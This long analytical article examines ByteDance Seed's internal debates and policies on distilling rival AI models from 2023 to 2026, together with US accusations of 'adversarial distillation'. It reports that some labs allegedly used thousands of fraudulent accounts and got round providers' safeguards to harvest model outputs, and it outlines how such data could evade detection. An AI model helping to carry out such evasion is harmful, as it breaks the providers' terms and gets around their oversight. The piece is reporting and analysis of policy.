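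Both uses begin with the same request and the same reply. They differ in what happens to the reply afterwards, which only ByteDance can see. Suppose one of its apps sends GPT a million questions a day and stores the conversations so that engineers can investigate complaints. The app would collect as many examples as Alpaca's entire dataset in about 75 minutes, and they would be better in one respect, since real users wrote the questions.

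Such records can be valuable. Zhao and colleagues offered free access to ChatGPT to collect them for WildChat, and found that the questions were more varied than those in the other collections they examined. A company that resells GPT inside an app gets the same kind of record as a by-product.

ByteDance's April 2023 checks on API calls wouldn't be enough here, because each call would have a legitimate purpose. Microsoft and OpenAI couldn't tell from the traffic whether replies were later used for training, and a large legitimate volume would make a modest number of extra requests harder to notice. ByteDance would have to check later, when somebody moves data from a product's logs towards a training set. At a minimum, it would need to record which model wrote each reply and stop the Seed team from taking those written by GPT.

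Without that record, an engineer could break the rule by accident. For example, an app might send difficult questions to GPT and easy ones to a ByteDance model, then save both sets of replies in one file labelled as the company's own user conversations. An engineer who trains a model on the best-rated replies in that file would probably select GPT's more often than chance, since GPT answered the questions that needed the stronger model.

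## January 2025 to July 2026: three proposals to drop the rule

Between January 2025 and July 2026, researchers at Seed proposed at least three times that ByteDance start distilling its competitors' models, and management refused each time, according to Luo Yihang, a journalist at the Chinese outlet Guixinren (硅星人). Pekingnology has the fullest English version of Luo's account. By the time of these proposals, distillation offered developers far more than it had in 2023.

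### Why distillation became more valuable

In 2023, student models mostly learned from finished answers. In late 2024, developers began to release reasoning models, which write out their intermediate steps before they answer. For a hard maths problem, this reasoning trace can run to thousands of tokens and include failed attempts and corrections. Like Orca in 2023, a student model trained on these traces learns from the procedure as well as the result.

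The main alternative to distillation, reinforcement learning, rewards a model's own correct attempts, so it works slowly when the model almost never succeeds. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts needs a thousand attempts on average to earn one reward, or 10 million tokens at 10,000 tokens per attempt. A teacher model that can solve the problem supplies a correct solution in about 10,000 tokens.

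DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind the reasoning model R1, compared the two methods directly in its paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It started with Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model. One copy went through more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on maths, programming and science problems. Another trained on about 800,000 examples that DeepSeek had prepared with R1, and had no reinforcement learning at all. These are the percentages each solved on the first attempt:

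| Model | Competition maths (AIME 2024) | Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Qwen 32B, trained on R1's outputs | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| *R1, for comparison* | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

The distilled model came within about ten points of its teacher on every test. In 2023, student models based on LLaMA had closed only a fifth of the gap with ChatGPT on school maths. The comparison leaves out the cost of making R1, but a company that distils a competitor's model doesn't pay that cost.

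Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compared two ways of improving an 8-billion-parameter model that had already learned from a larger model's answers. Reinforcement learning raised its score on the same maths test from 55.0 to 67.6 and took 17,920 GPU hours. In the other method, the smaller model wrote its own solutions and learned to match the larger model's probabilities for each token. This raised the score to 74.4 in 1,800 GPU hours, about a tenth of the computing time.

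The teacher there was another Qwen model, so this was self-distillation, which ByteDance allows. But a company can save time this way only if it already has a better model of its own, or can read the probabilities of a competitor's open-weight model.

The best model isn't always the best teacher, either. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) found, in more than a thousand experiments on assembling reasoning data, that Alibaba's QwQ-32B taught better than R1, although R1 scored higher on tests. The project's 7-billion-parameter student, trained on 1.2 million examples, solved 53% of the problems in a 2025 maths competition, 15 percentage points more than the student of the same size that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs. A lab therefore had good options even without access to the strongest American models.

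Records of tool use have a similar appeal. A model fixing a bug may search a project for the relevant file, edit it, run the tests, read the error message and try again. People rarely publish such records step by step, and paying programmers to write them is slow. A competent model produces one every time it does the task, and the tests show which attempts worked. A student model trained on these records learns to choose each action based on everything that came before it.

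Zhang Chi, who worked on maths and coding at Seed from 2025 to 2026, explained in *A Year Inside ByteDance's AI Lab* that distillation is tempting because asking Gemini, Claude or GPT for a worked solution is much quicker than finding and paying someone who can write one.

### After DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. According to Zhang Chi, Seed had decided only in December that it had caught up with OpenAI's GPT-4o, "by their own standard". After R1, the team realised that catching up with GPT-4o wasn't enough.

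Some researchers thought Seed had as much talent and computing power as DeepSeek but couldn't match its models' reasoning. They asked why Seed shouldn't train on American models' outputs if the unproven rumours about DeepSeek were true and competitors were doing so.

According to Pekingnology, they proposed adding answers from leading proprietary American models to Seed's training data. They wanted to keep ByteDance's own pretraining and use the answers only as a supplement, mainly to improve reasoning. This was sensible on the 2023 evidence, since Gudibande and colleagues had found that imitation worked best for a developer with a strong base model. One technical weakness, which the reports don't mention, was that OpenAI showed customers only a summary of the reasoning of o1, its main reasoning model at the time, so ByteDance would have paid for answers without the full traces.

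It would also have been awkward to approve, given ByteDance's public promise that month about Doubao-1.5-pro.

Management rejected the proposal, but it's unclear who made the decision. 胡说成理 notes that the reports don't name anyone, and infers that it was Zhang Yiming because he was already sitting in on Seed's main technical reviews. 高允毅 says that Zhang refused because he wanted Seed to learn how to think rather than imitate R1's mutterings.

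The two accounts describe different proposals. In 高允毅's version, the researchers seem to have wanted to copy R1, an open-weight model. If Zhang had personally forbidden the use of R1 in January, it is hard to see how Seed could have openly reported in June that it had trained Seed-Coder on R1's solutions. Guixinren's version, in which the refusal concerned proprietary American models, fits the public evidence much better.

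Zhang Chi recalls that when he arrived at Seed in early 2025, nearly the entire department was trying to build its own reasoning model through reinforcement learning. That work produced Seed1.5-Thinking, which customers could test by April.

### Data in place of chips

The argument came up again in a different form around the end of 2025. Leading American labs were installing large numbers of Nvidia's new Blackwell chips, which US export controls kept Chinese companies from buying. ByteDance relied heavily on the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with those controls.

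Nvidia rates the H20 at about 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second and the B200, a Blackwell chip, at about 2,250 trillion, roughly fifteen times as many. Real training never reaches these speeds, and the ratio varies with the task. A company can partly compensate by using more chips, but larger clusters break down more often. In an example from 高允毅, if each of 10,000 chips fails once in 100,000 hours, one fails every 10 hours. With fifteen times as many chips, one would fail every 40 minutes, and each failure can interrupt the training run.

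Slow training also means fewer chances to learn from mistakes. Zhang Chi cited a rumour that Google could complete a full round of pretraining and post-training in three months, and said ByteDance probably needed six. He also said that Seed reserved its fastest chips for the pretraining and post-training teams, and that other teams, including his own, used H20s.

The researchers now defended distillation by arguing that data could substitute for computing power. A competitor's model had taken thousands of experiments to develop, most of which presumably failed. By studying and training on its outputs, Seed could avoid repeating many of those experiments and use its limited computing power on methods that already worked. 胡说成理 describes the traces as condensed computing power, because another company has already run the reasoning on its own chips.

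This argument is good for post-training but weaker for pretraining. A few million traces can train a model to use the knowledge it already has, as the Qwen experiments showed, but they contain far less knowledge than the trillions of tokens in pretraining. DeepSeek's paper reported striking results for distillation but cautioned that going beyond the current frontier might still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning. So distillation could have made up for only some of the H20's slowness.

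Support inside Seed was much broader this time. According to Pekingnology, the idea that Seed should distil "if all else fails" was spreading, but top management again withheld approval. 高允毅 says Zhang refused and that ByteDance chose to spend more instead. The company raised its 2026 AI infrastructure budget to more than 200 billion yuan and expanded its data centres in northern China.

The timing of this debate is a little uncertain. 胡说成理 lists Claude 4.8 among the American models whose progress frightened Seed's researchers, but Anthropic released Opus 4.8 in May 2026, several months after the debate supposedly took place. Either the writer added the examples later, or the debate continued well into the spring.

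ByteDance's hardware was also more varied than the contrast between H20s and Blackwells suggests. Zhang Chi said the company definitely owned some H100s, bought before the controls covered them, and that he knew it was buying B300s, a Blackwell model, possibly for use outside China. He thought teams in a hurry avoided training on Chinese-made chips because the chips were hard to use well. That had changed at least somewhat by December 2026, when Yicai Global's *ByteDance Trains AI Models on Chinese Chips, Shuns Shortcuts* reported that ByteDance had finished pretraining its Seed-OSS models on Chinese chips.

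### Kimi K3 and the open-weight compromise

Until Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, Seed's researchers could say they trailed American labs because those labs had better access to chips. Moonshot was also a Chinese company, with fewer people and less money than ByteDance, but its language model was in the same broad class as the best American ones.

However, K3 isn't clean proof that a lab can do without the best hardware. The title of The Information's *Chinese AI Startup Moonshot Seeks More Nvidia Blackwell Chips for Next Model* implies that Moonshot already had some Blackwell chips. Still, the comparison with K3 was painful for Seed, and the calls for distillation grew louder.

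Researchers proposed systematically collecting competitors' outputs, including reasoning traces, code, examples of tool use and answers to complex tasks. They argued that this would quickly improve the abilities that mattered most on benchmarks and to users. As a compromise, some suggested distilling only open-weight models, not proprietary ones.

The compromise resolved most of the practical objections. ByteDance could run the teacher on its own servers, without false accounts or an API contract, and would get the complete traces. It could also use the faster method from the Qwen experiments if it could reconcile the two models' tokenizers.

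The data would have been cheap. K3's output costs about $15 per million tokens through Moonshot's service, according to 36氪's *Kimi正式开源* (2026). DeepSeek used 800,000 examples for its distilled models, and the same number of 10,000-token traces from K3 would cost about $120,000 at that price. This figure is only a guide to the scale, since buying the traces that way would have meant accepting Moonshot's terms of service.

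Running K3 in-house would have been harder than it sounds, because a server has to hold all 2.8 trillion of the model's parameters in memory, even though it uses only about 50 billion for each token. An H20 has 96 gigabytes of memory, so even at half a byte per parameter, the parameters alone would fill about 15 of them. In Ji and Pedone's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*, an analyst named Weinbach says that running it well takes racks of Blackwell chips, at $4 million to $6 million a rack. ByteDance could easily afford that, but getting the racks into China was the problem. It could have made do with H20s, whose disadvantage is much smaller for running models than for training them.

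Moonshot released K3 under a modified MIT licence, which 36氪 describes as fairly relaxed about commercial use. The modified licence for its earlier model K2 required any product with more than 100 million monthly users to display the name "Kimi K2" prominently. If K3's licence has a similar clause and a student model counts as a derivative, Doubao might have had to display the name of a competitor's model. And if there was any truth in the American accusation that Moonshot had distilled K3 from Claude, ByteDance would have been learning from Claude indirectly.

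Still, lawyers and engineers can usually solve these problems. The compromise was a strong proposal for getting most of the benefit of distillation at a fraction of the risk, and it reportedly had considerable support inside Seed.

Zhang Yiming refused it. Guixinren reports that he ruled out both proprietary and open-weight models. He argued that Seed could accept being behind for a while but shouldn't catch up by training on a competitor's capabilities. This objection applies to K3 as much as to GPT, because it concerns where Seed's abilities come from, not contracts.

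### Is the sequence reliable?

Guixinren is the only source for the story of three separate debates. 胡说成理 acknowledges this and adds that outsiders can't cross-check the story, though its details don't contradict known facts. 高允毅's version credits public reports for the sequence, so it shouldn't count as an independent source.

Other sources confirm that Seed argued about distillation. According to 杨, two employees told The Information that the dispute was long-standing and flared up whenever a Chinese competitor released a strong open model. That sounds more like one continuing argument than three formal ones. The employees' account fits the debates after R1 and K3 well, but not the one about Blackwell, which American hardware supposedly provoked.

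The best confirmation came on 3 December 2026, when Zhu Wenjia, a member of Seed's management, said publicly that Seed had discussed distillation internally and decided against it. 邓 and 张 (2026) report in *字节Seed首次分享大模型技术思考和路线* that Zhu called distillation the easiest choice for anyone who wanted to release a fairly strong model within a few months. The published summary doesn't give dates, the number of discussions, or the name of the person who decided.

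In the podcast, recorded in April 2026, Zhang Chi said that American companies had their own data pipelines, "but we sort of spent too much time on distillation", and that "we" probably had the best distillation technique. He more likely meant Chinese labs in general than ByteDance, because the interviewer had asked about the advantages of China's AI industry over America's. Elsewhere he attributed distillation to "some companies" and "a lot of companies in China", without naming his former employer. If he did mean ByteDance, the company had spent considerable time on distillation despite management's refusals. He never mentioned a ban, which is slightly surprising because he had just left a team whose leaders had supposedly refused distillation twice.

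### The July meeting

Zhang Yiming's refusal became known through an all-hands meeting of the Seed team in late July 2026. 高允毅, writing on 7 August, places the meeting two weeks earlier, around 24 July. If that estimate is right, the researchers were arguing about a teacher model they couldn't yet download, because Moonshot didn't publish K3's weights until the evening of 27 July. Moonshot had already said it would release the model.

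Two employees described the meeting to The Information. Other leaders spoke first and explained why the company wouldn't use distillation to get ahead. Then Zhang, who had rarely spoken at Seed's meetings, said ByteDance "should be willing to sacrifice some short-term gains for longer-term goals", but didn't explain what the goals were. Zhang may have made the decision not to distill, but Seed's own leaders were already defending it when he spoke.

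The Paper, citing people inside ByteDance, reported a fuller version on 6 August. Zhang told staff that developing models required "long-termism and delayed gratification" (Reuters' translation), and contrasted this with using other people's output to climb the leaderboards for a while. He also thought that distillation interfered with real long-term breakthroughs.

The Beijing News reported the same remarks that day, citing what it described as its own ByteDance insider. 罗 (2026), in *张一鸣：字节seed不会依赖AI蒸馏技术改进模型*, adds that Seed wouldn't rely on distillation even if it temporarily fell behind. The Chinese sentence about delayed gratification is nearly identical in both papers. Two people recalling a speech from two weeks earlier would be unlikely to word it so similarly, so both papers probably got it from the same person or from a prepared text. This suggests that somebody at ByteDance wanted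 the remarks in the press, though they may still be accurate.

Guixinren gives the bluntest version: "We can accept being temporarily behind, but do not distill." It reports that Zhang told Seed this on several occasions, so the quote may not come from the July meeting. No outlet has published a recording or transcript.

On 6 August, chief executive Liang Rubo told a company-wide meeting that ByteDance would keep developing its language models in-house and accept a short-term lag, according to *张一鸣定调坚持自研后，字节开了一场全员会* (吕, 2026). Liang's support shows that the decision was now the company's official position, not only its founder's opinion.

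### The 2026 policy and how ByteDance checks it

After the July meeting, Seed adopted a more explicit policy. Its researchers may still distil ByteDance's own models, but they may not use any competitor's model, proprietary or open-weight, as a teacher. Guixinren says the policy covers K3 specifically.

The Paper and Guixinren both report that ByteDance enforces the ban partly through API checks. According to 吕, Seed looks for anomalies in API use and has strengthened its filtering of data from open models, to prevent developers from privately calling outside models and training on the results. Guixinren adds that the company tries to trace suspected cases to their source.

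Nobody has explained what counts as an anomaly. A plausible sign would be that a team with a legitimate reason to call a competitor's API, such as benchmarking, suddenly sends 100,000 different questions and stores every answer. Benchmarking usually repeats the same few thousand questions for each new version of a model.

API checks are less useful for the models that the policy newly covers, because an engineer who runs an open-weight model on ByteDance's servers makes no call to an outside company. A model as large as K3 would be hard to hide because it occupies several servers, but a 32-billion-parameter model can run on a single H20 among tens of thousands of chips. *OpenThoughts* showed that a model that size can be an excellent teacher. ByteDance would have to monitor which models its employees download and run, or examine the training data.

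Open weights do make the data easier to examine. Anyone who suspects that K3 wrote a text can run K3 and see how probable it finds each token, then compare this with another model's probabilities:

score = (1/n) Σ_t [log p_K3(y_t | x, y_<t) − log p_other(y_t | x, y_<t)]

Here x is the question, y is the suspect answer and n is its length in tokens, assuming that the two models share a tokenizer. If K3 typically gives each token twice the probability that the other model does, the score is about 0.69. An answer that K3 wrote should score higher than one a person wrote. A better model also predicts human writing better, so engineers would first need to score texts they know people wrote. Paraphrasing would weaken the signal. No report describes ByteDance using this method, which would require the company to run K3, a model it forbids as a teacher.

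The 2026 policy differs from the 2023 rule in almost every respect:

| | The 2023 rule | The 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Competitors' models covered | GPT | all, both proprietary and open-weight |
| ByteDance's own models | not mentioned | self-distillation allowed |
| Forbidden use | putting GPT-generated data in the training set | using a competitor's model as a teacher |
| Evaluation | allowed, to a limited extent | not mentioned |
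| Labelling and filtering data | unclear, though ByteDance said it removed GPT annotations | not mentioned |
| Who must follow it | "the model team" | Seed |
| Enforcement | checks on GPT API calls, training in OpenAI's terms, similarity tests on samples | detection of unusual API use, filtering of open-model data, tracing of suspected cases |
| Who described it | ByteDance, eight months later | unnamed insiders, within weeks |

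Unlike the 2023 rule, which was tied to OpenAI's contract, the 2026 policy forbids things no contract prohibits, such as training on the outputs of a model whose licence permits it.

The reported refusals of 2025 and early 2026 suggest an intermediate stage. According to Guixinren's account of the debate after R1, management rejected data from leading American models in general, which would include Claude and Gemini as well as GPT, while researchers still saw the use of open-weight models as negotiable in July 2026.

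The reports also don't say whether the ban on using competitors' models as teachers would forbid a filter like Seed-Coder's, which was trained on DeepSeek's scores but passed none of DeepSeek's text to the main model.

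## August 2026: how the 2023 date was reported, and the dispute over motive

Several sources confirm that Zhang rejected distillation in July 2026. The evidence for a 2023 ban is much weaker, but the two claims soon appeared together in headlines.

The Information first reported the July meeting on 5 August, in *ByteDance's Founder Rules Out Distillation on AI Models*, which relied on two employees for Zhang's remarks. The article doesn't appear to have dated the ban. 杨, who summarized it in Chinese the next morning, gave no year and said only that Seed had been arguing about distillation for a long time.

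Chinese news organisations found their own sources on 6 August. The Paper and the Beijing News carried matching reports, and National Business Daily's *张一鸣定调后，字节开了一场全员会* (2026) had a similar sentence from an unnamed source. LatePost's *字节讨论训超5万亿参数模型* (陈 and 高, 2026), published that evening, gave the fullest account. It reported that Zhang appeared alongside Wu Yonghui, told researchers not to be too anxious about lagging behind, praised the video model Seedance and warned against letting the current enthusiasm for coding set the team's direction. Distillation was one topic among several. Most of this is missing from the other reports, so LatePost probably had a separate source.

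None of these articles mentions 2023.

### Where the date came from

Among the August reports, the 2023 date first appears in Luo Yihang's article for Guixinren, *字节Seed为什么不蒸馏别的模型？* ("Why doesn't ByteDance's Seed distil other models?"), also published on 6 August. Luo wrote that ByteDance had made its opposition to distillation clear in 2023, long before the practice became an issue between China and the United States. As evidence, he described the April requirement and the later inspection.

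His details match ByteDance's own statement of December 2023, so they do little to confirm it independently.

Pekingnology translated Luo's report into English the same day. The body of its article accurately describes the rule as a requirement from the model team about GPT-generated material. But the article's opening sentence refers to "rival artificial-intelligence models" in general and presents the rule as proof that Zhang's opposition to distillation was several years old. Luo's passage on 2023 doesn't mention Zhang.

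That evening, New York time, Semafor's *ByteDance forbids distillation of rival AI models* (2026) reported in one sentence that the founder had forbidden distillation, and in the next that the policy reportedly dated to 2023. It credited Pekingnology for the date. The Next Web then merged the two sentences, writing that Zhang "reportedly banned researchers from distilling rival AI models in 2023". That sentence also credited The Information with the report of the ban, which makes the date look like part of the original scoop. The Next Web's article shares several points with Semafor's, including a prediction from The Economist that Chinese and American models will continue to converge, so its writer may have worked from Semafor's article.

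At each step, the writer made a small, understandable simplification, and together these turned a model team's rule about one company's data into a founder's ban on distilling any rival. The three English articles also left out The Verge's 2023 report, so their readers learned that ByteDance had banned distillation in 2023 but not that a journalist had accused the company of distillation that same year. 胡说成理 connected the two on 17 August, observing that the rule hadn't prevented what The Verge reported.

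Other outlets were more careful. The Standard's *ByteDance founder tells staff to avoid AI distillation The Paper reports* covered only Zhang's recent remarks. TechNode cautioned that nobody had reported a company-wide ban. That caution matters even more for the 2023 rule, which was narrower and evidently didn't bind every ByteDance researcher.

### Who set the 2023 rule?

No source shows Zhang issuing it. Luo attributes it to the model team, as ByteDance did in 2023.

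Luo also writes that Seed itself rejected the first of the later proposals, in January 2025, and that the company's top management did not support the second. The researchers got a direct answer from Zhang only in the third debate, in July 2026. Luo reports that Zhang had told Seed several times not to distil, but he doesn't date those remarks, and they could all come from the last year or two.

胡说成理's article also suggests a later date. It presents the ban as Zhang's first major technical judgement after a period of intensive study of AI. That would be hard to reconcile with a decision in April 2023, less than two years after he admitted to struggling in technical meetings.

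Zhang could still have known about the rule or approved it, since Heath reported that he followed Project Seed closely. The rival executive whom 高允毅 quoted also credited Zhang with a decision against distillation, without giving a date. But a manager or company lawyer could easily have issued a rule about one supplier's data without asking the founder. If the head of the model team issued it, that was Zhu Wenjia, who led Project Seed in 2023. Nobody has publicly named him as its author either.

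So the headlines seem to have joined Zhang's words from 2026 to an earlier rule that somebody else may have written.

### The American accusations

The American threats that made the 2023 date newsworthy developed over about five months in 2026. The table draws on 胡说成理 and, for April's events, on Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), a Chinese commentary sharply critical of the American position.

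| Date in 2026 | Who acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| mid-February | OpenAI | told a House committee that DeepSeek had got round its safeguards to distil GPT models |
| 23 February | Anthropic | accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude |
| 22 April | House Foreign Affairs Committee | advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act |
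| 23 April | White House science office | issued a memorandum on "adversarial distillation", which it blamed mainly on groups in China |
| June | Anthropic | told the Senate Banking Committee that Alibaba's Qwen team had held 28.8 million exchanges with Claude in 44 days |
| 22 July | Michael Kratsios, head of the White House science office | accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5 into Kimi K3 |
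| 22 July, some hours later | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent | raised the possibility of sanctions and blacklisting |

According to Fudan University, the April memorandum acknowledged that legitimate distillation is an essential part of the AI industry, but objected to companies that used proxy accounts and evasion techniques to copy American models on an industrial scale. It promised that the government would share information with AI companies and explore ways to hold foreign offenders accountable. The State Department also instructed its diplomats to raise the matter with other governments, in a cable that named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

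Three months later, Kratsios went much further by linking a particular Chinese model, Moonshot's K3, to a particular American one, Anthropic's Fable 5. The dates are a serious problem for his accusation, because Anthropic made Fable 5 publicly available on 1 July and Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July. 胡说成理 cites two American AI specialists, Lambert and Hancock, who said the accusation made no technical sense. Two weeks is certainly too short to build a 2.8-trillion-parameter model. A team that already had the base model could perhaps have added a last round of training on Fable 5's answers, but that would be a much smaller matter than Kratsios suggested.

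The case was weak, but that was not reassuring for a company in ByteDance's position. Bessent threatened sanctions within hours, so an accusation could evidently be dangerous even without proof.

### Did Anthropic accuse every major lab except ByteDance?

The Next Web called ByteDance "the one Chinese lab Anthropic did not accuse" in its headline, but the article limits this claim to major labs. Pekingnology gives the longest list of companies Anthropic accused: Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai, the developer of the GLM models. ByteDance is not on it, and 罗 also reported that Anthropic's list did not include Seed's models.

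But Baidu and Tencent aren't on Pekingnology's list either, and both are large Chinese companies that develop their own language models. The Next Web's claim is true only if they aren't counted as major labs, perhaps because their models attract less attention abroad. Semafor made the safer claim that ByteDance was not one of the companies Anthropic had accused.

The absence is consistent with a working ban but is only modest evidence for one, because Anthropic can accuse a company only after noticing suspicious traffic and tracing it to its source. The Alibaba figures show why this can be difficult. Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges from almost 25,000 accounts in 44 days, or about 26 per account per day, which an ordinary programmer could easily send. Anthropic must have found something that connected the accounts, and a smaller or more careful operation might have escaped detection.

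Anthropic's records also cover only the use of its own models, so they would not show whether Seed had trained on answers from GPT or Gemini, or had run K3 on its own servers.

### What ByteDance had to lose

Bessent threatened financial sanctions and placement on the Entity List. Sanctions can prohibit American companies and banks from doing business with a firm. The Entity List is a Commerce Department blacklist, and American suppliers need a licence to sell controlled technology to companies on it.

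Either would hurt ByteDance more than it would hurt Moonshot. TikTok depends on advertisers, app stores and payment systems, many of them American. ByteDance's AI work also depends on Nvidia's chips, so a blacklisting could hurt Seed even if the government took no action against TikTok.

According to The Information, as quoted by Pekingnology, people close to the company said one reason for the ban was "ByteDance's complicated history with the U.S. government" over TikTok. Shopifreaks' *ByteDance founder Zhang Yiming rules out distillation on its AI models* (2026), a summary on an e-commerce news site, attributes the explanation to two employees who attended the meeting. Pekingnology's version is more reliable because it quotes the article. The difference matters because people "close to the company" may not have heard the decision discussed.

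According to Shopifreaks, the employees reasoned that training on American models' outputs would bring new scrutiny from Washington, and that ByteDance still had a lot to protect. It had sold most of TikTok's American data security operation in 2025 but continued to run the app's commercial business worldwide.

The headlines omitted the qualifier "one reason" and gave only the political motive. Shopifreaks' headline gives it as "to keep Washington away from TikTok", and Hess (2026) is titled *ByteDance founder shuns AI distillation, wary of more US scrutiny*.

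### Two denials

Luo contradicted this explanation, reporting that TikTok's future had "almost zero" weight in the decision. He prefaces the claim with "we understand" but doesn't name a source. Much of what follows is his own interpretation. Luo argues that the "longer-term goals" Zhang left unexplained must have meant better AI, because Zhang now cares far more about AI than about TikTok. He may well be right, but this is a judgement about Zhang's priorities, and Zhang doesn't give this explanation in any published account of the meeting.

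Liang Rubo's denial is better documented. He told staff on 6 August that he had seen an outside report the day before attributing ByteDance's insistence on developing its own models to external pressure. National Business Daily quotes him calling this "瞎猜的", a wild guess. He said the real reason was that ByteDance wanted the team to delay gratification and build solid technical foundations, which mattered for achieving artificial general intelligence in the long run. 吕 reported the same denial in slightly different words.

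Liang is the only person in the August dispute who spoke under his own name, and as chief executive he must know why the company adopted its policy. He also went further than Luo by denying that outside pressure of any kind was a motive. An insider who gives TikTok almost no weight as a motive could still have worried about chip supply.

But he would probably have said the same thing if The Information had been right. A Chinese chief executive who admitted to restricting research for fear of Washington would look weak at home and disappoint the researchers who had lost the argument. He might also encourage American officials to threaten the company again. Denying it carried no risk, so the denial can't settle much. 胡说成理 tells readers to decide for themselves how much to discount it.

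ByteDance's explanation has been consistent. In December, Zhu Wenjia again gave only technical reasons, according to 邓 and 张. LatePost reports that Zhang also objected on technical grounds at the July meeting. He thought a team copying Claude could approach it but would find it hard to overtake it. 陈 and 高 don't mention TikTok, although their source described the meeting in some detail. If Zhang had talked about Washington there, somebody would probably have told one of the reporters. He may have thought about it without saying so to a large audience.

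### What the dates can prove

The Next Web argues that a policy from 2023 can't have been designed to avoid sanctions that nobody threatened until 2026. This is correct, but it doesn't rule out American pressure as a motive, because the US was putting pressure on ByteDance long before the dispute over distillation.

President Trump tried to ban TikTok in 2020. In March 2023, the Biden administration demanded that the app's Chinese owners sell their shares or face a possible ban, and on 23 March members of a House committee questioned TikTok's chief executive, Shou Zi Chew, for about five hours. ByteDance says it introduced its rule in April. The rule predates the sanction threats, but TikTok was already in danger, so managers had an obvious reason to worry about engineers in Beijing using an American company's technology against that company's terms.

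There is no direct evidence that TikTok influenced the 2023 rule. OpenAI's contract is a simpler explanation, and the one that ByteDance's own statement suggests. It also explains the rule's narrow scope, because a rule written to comply with OpenAI's terms would look roughly like the one ByteDance described. If ByteDance had been worried about harm to research or about Washington, it would have had reason to ban the use of data from other models, such as Claude, as well as GPT.

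The political explanation also fits poorly with the reporting from 2023. If ByteDance had been very worried about Washington, it should have enforced the rule strictly, but Heath's sources described heavy and improper use of OpenAI's models until late in the year. The same evidence is hard to reconcile with Luo's account, which traces a principle back to that period.

ByteDance also turned out to have little to fear at that time, since the only known consequence of Heath's article was that OpenAI suspended its account. Distillation became a much greater political risk in 2026.

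The timing of the first of the later refusals raises the same problem. After DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, researchers proposed using American models' answers, and management refused. The day before the release, a law had taken effect requiring ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or see the app banned, and TikTok had briefly become unavailable to American users. Management may have refused for purely technical reasons, but it would be surprising if nobody involved had considered TikTok.

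The political explanation fits the dates best in July 2026. The Seed meeting probably took place on 23 or 24 July, a day or two after Kratsios and Bessent made their threats. But Moonshot had announced K3 only six days before the threats, and K3 had revived the argument inside Seed, so Zhang would have had a reason to speak that week even without them.

The 2023 date doesn't show which of these explanations is right. Even if ByteDance adopted a narrow rule in 2023 to comply with a contract, it could have widened the rule three years later for political reasons, technical reasons or both.

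### What the ban on open-weight models can prove

A better argument against the political motive is that the 2026 policy forbade distilling K3 in-house. 胡说成理 argues that this distillation would have posed no risk to TikTok, so a policy meant only to protect TikTok would not have forbidden it.

Luo's account of the third debate supports this. The researchers who proposed the open-weight compromise evidently assumed that management objected at least partly because of legal and political risks, and Zhang still refused.

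In late June, after Anthropic's letter to the Senate, Alibaba said through the press that it did not train its models on the outputs of proprietary AI models and that it respected intellectual property law. A company that mainly wanted to answer American accusations would make a promise like Alibaba's, which does not rule out training on the outputs of open-weight models. ByteDance gave up distilling open-weight models too, which it did not need to do for this purpose.

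Still, there was some risk. When Zhang refused the compromise, the White House had just accused Moonshot of building K3 from stolen American capabilities. If Seed had trained on K3, an American official could have accused ByteDance of benefiting from the same theft. That accusation might have been unfair, but the one against Moonshot quite possibly was too. Other Chinese models carried a similar risk, because Anthropic had made similar accusations against Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai, which all publish open-weight models.

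A complete ban is also easier to defend in public. If Seed had distilled only K3 and a future version of Doubao sometimes called itself Claude, ByteDance would have had to convince Washington that the trait came through Moonshot's model and not directly from Claude. Outsiders would have had no good way to check. With a complete ban, ByteDance can simply say that it distils no other company's models, though that claim is no easier to verify.

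These considerations make a political motive for the wider ban possible, but they don't explain all of it. ByteDance could have exempted American open-weight models, such as those OpenAI released in August 2025 under a permissive licence, since nobody could call distilling them theft. No report mentions an exemption. An objection to learning from competitors at all better explains the policy's full scope, and every account of Zhang's own words gives that reason.

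The purely technical explanation has a weakness too, because Seed reported in June 2025 that it had trained Seed-Coder on R1's solutions. If ByteDance's leaders already believed that learning from a competitor's model would hold back their research, they still let Seed do it and publish the results. Between then and July 2026, K3 made distillation more tempting, Zhang became more involved in technical decisions, and American officials began to threaten sanctions. Any of these could have led ByteDance to tighten its policy, and all three may well have contributed.

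The Information's sources and Luo therefore disagree less than they first appear to. The Information reported that TikTok was one reason for the ban, and 胡说成理 accepts that it may have been one, though not the main one. Luo concedes that TikTok's prospects, Anthropic's accusations and the growing political risk made ByteDance's refusal to distil easier to explain. He denies only that they were enough to create the principle.

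## August to December 2026: ByteDance's technical reasons and the cost of abstaining

Reports of the July meeting gave Zhang's conclusion about distillation but little of his reasoning. Zhu Wenjia gave much more reasoning on 3 December 2026, in a speech to young researchers who had won ByteDance scholarships. Seed posted the speech on its official account, according to 王, and 凤凰网科技's *字节Seed首次系统披露AGI路线* (2026) reprinted it. The speech is the best-documented statement of ByteDance's position, because a named manager made it and the text is public.

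In 2023, Heath had identified Zhu as the leader of Project Seed, the team then relying on GPT. So Zhu should know who set the 2023 rule and how well it worked, but neither the rule nor The Verge's report comes up in the speech.

### Reasoning that leaves no text

Zhu expects distillation to lose value because reasoning traces will become harder to read. He thinks models will do more of their reasoning in "latent space", the numbers that pass between a model's layers, rather than in words. The text a competitor can still collect may be strange.

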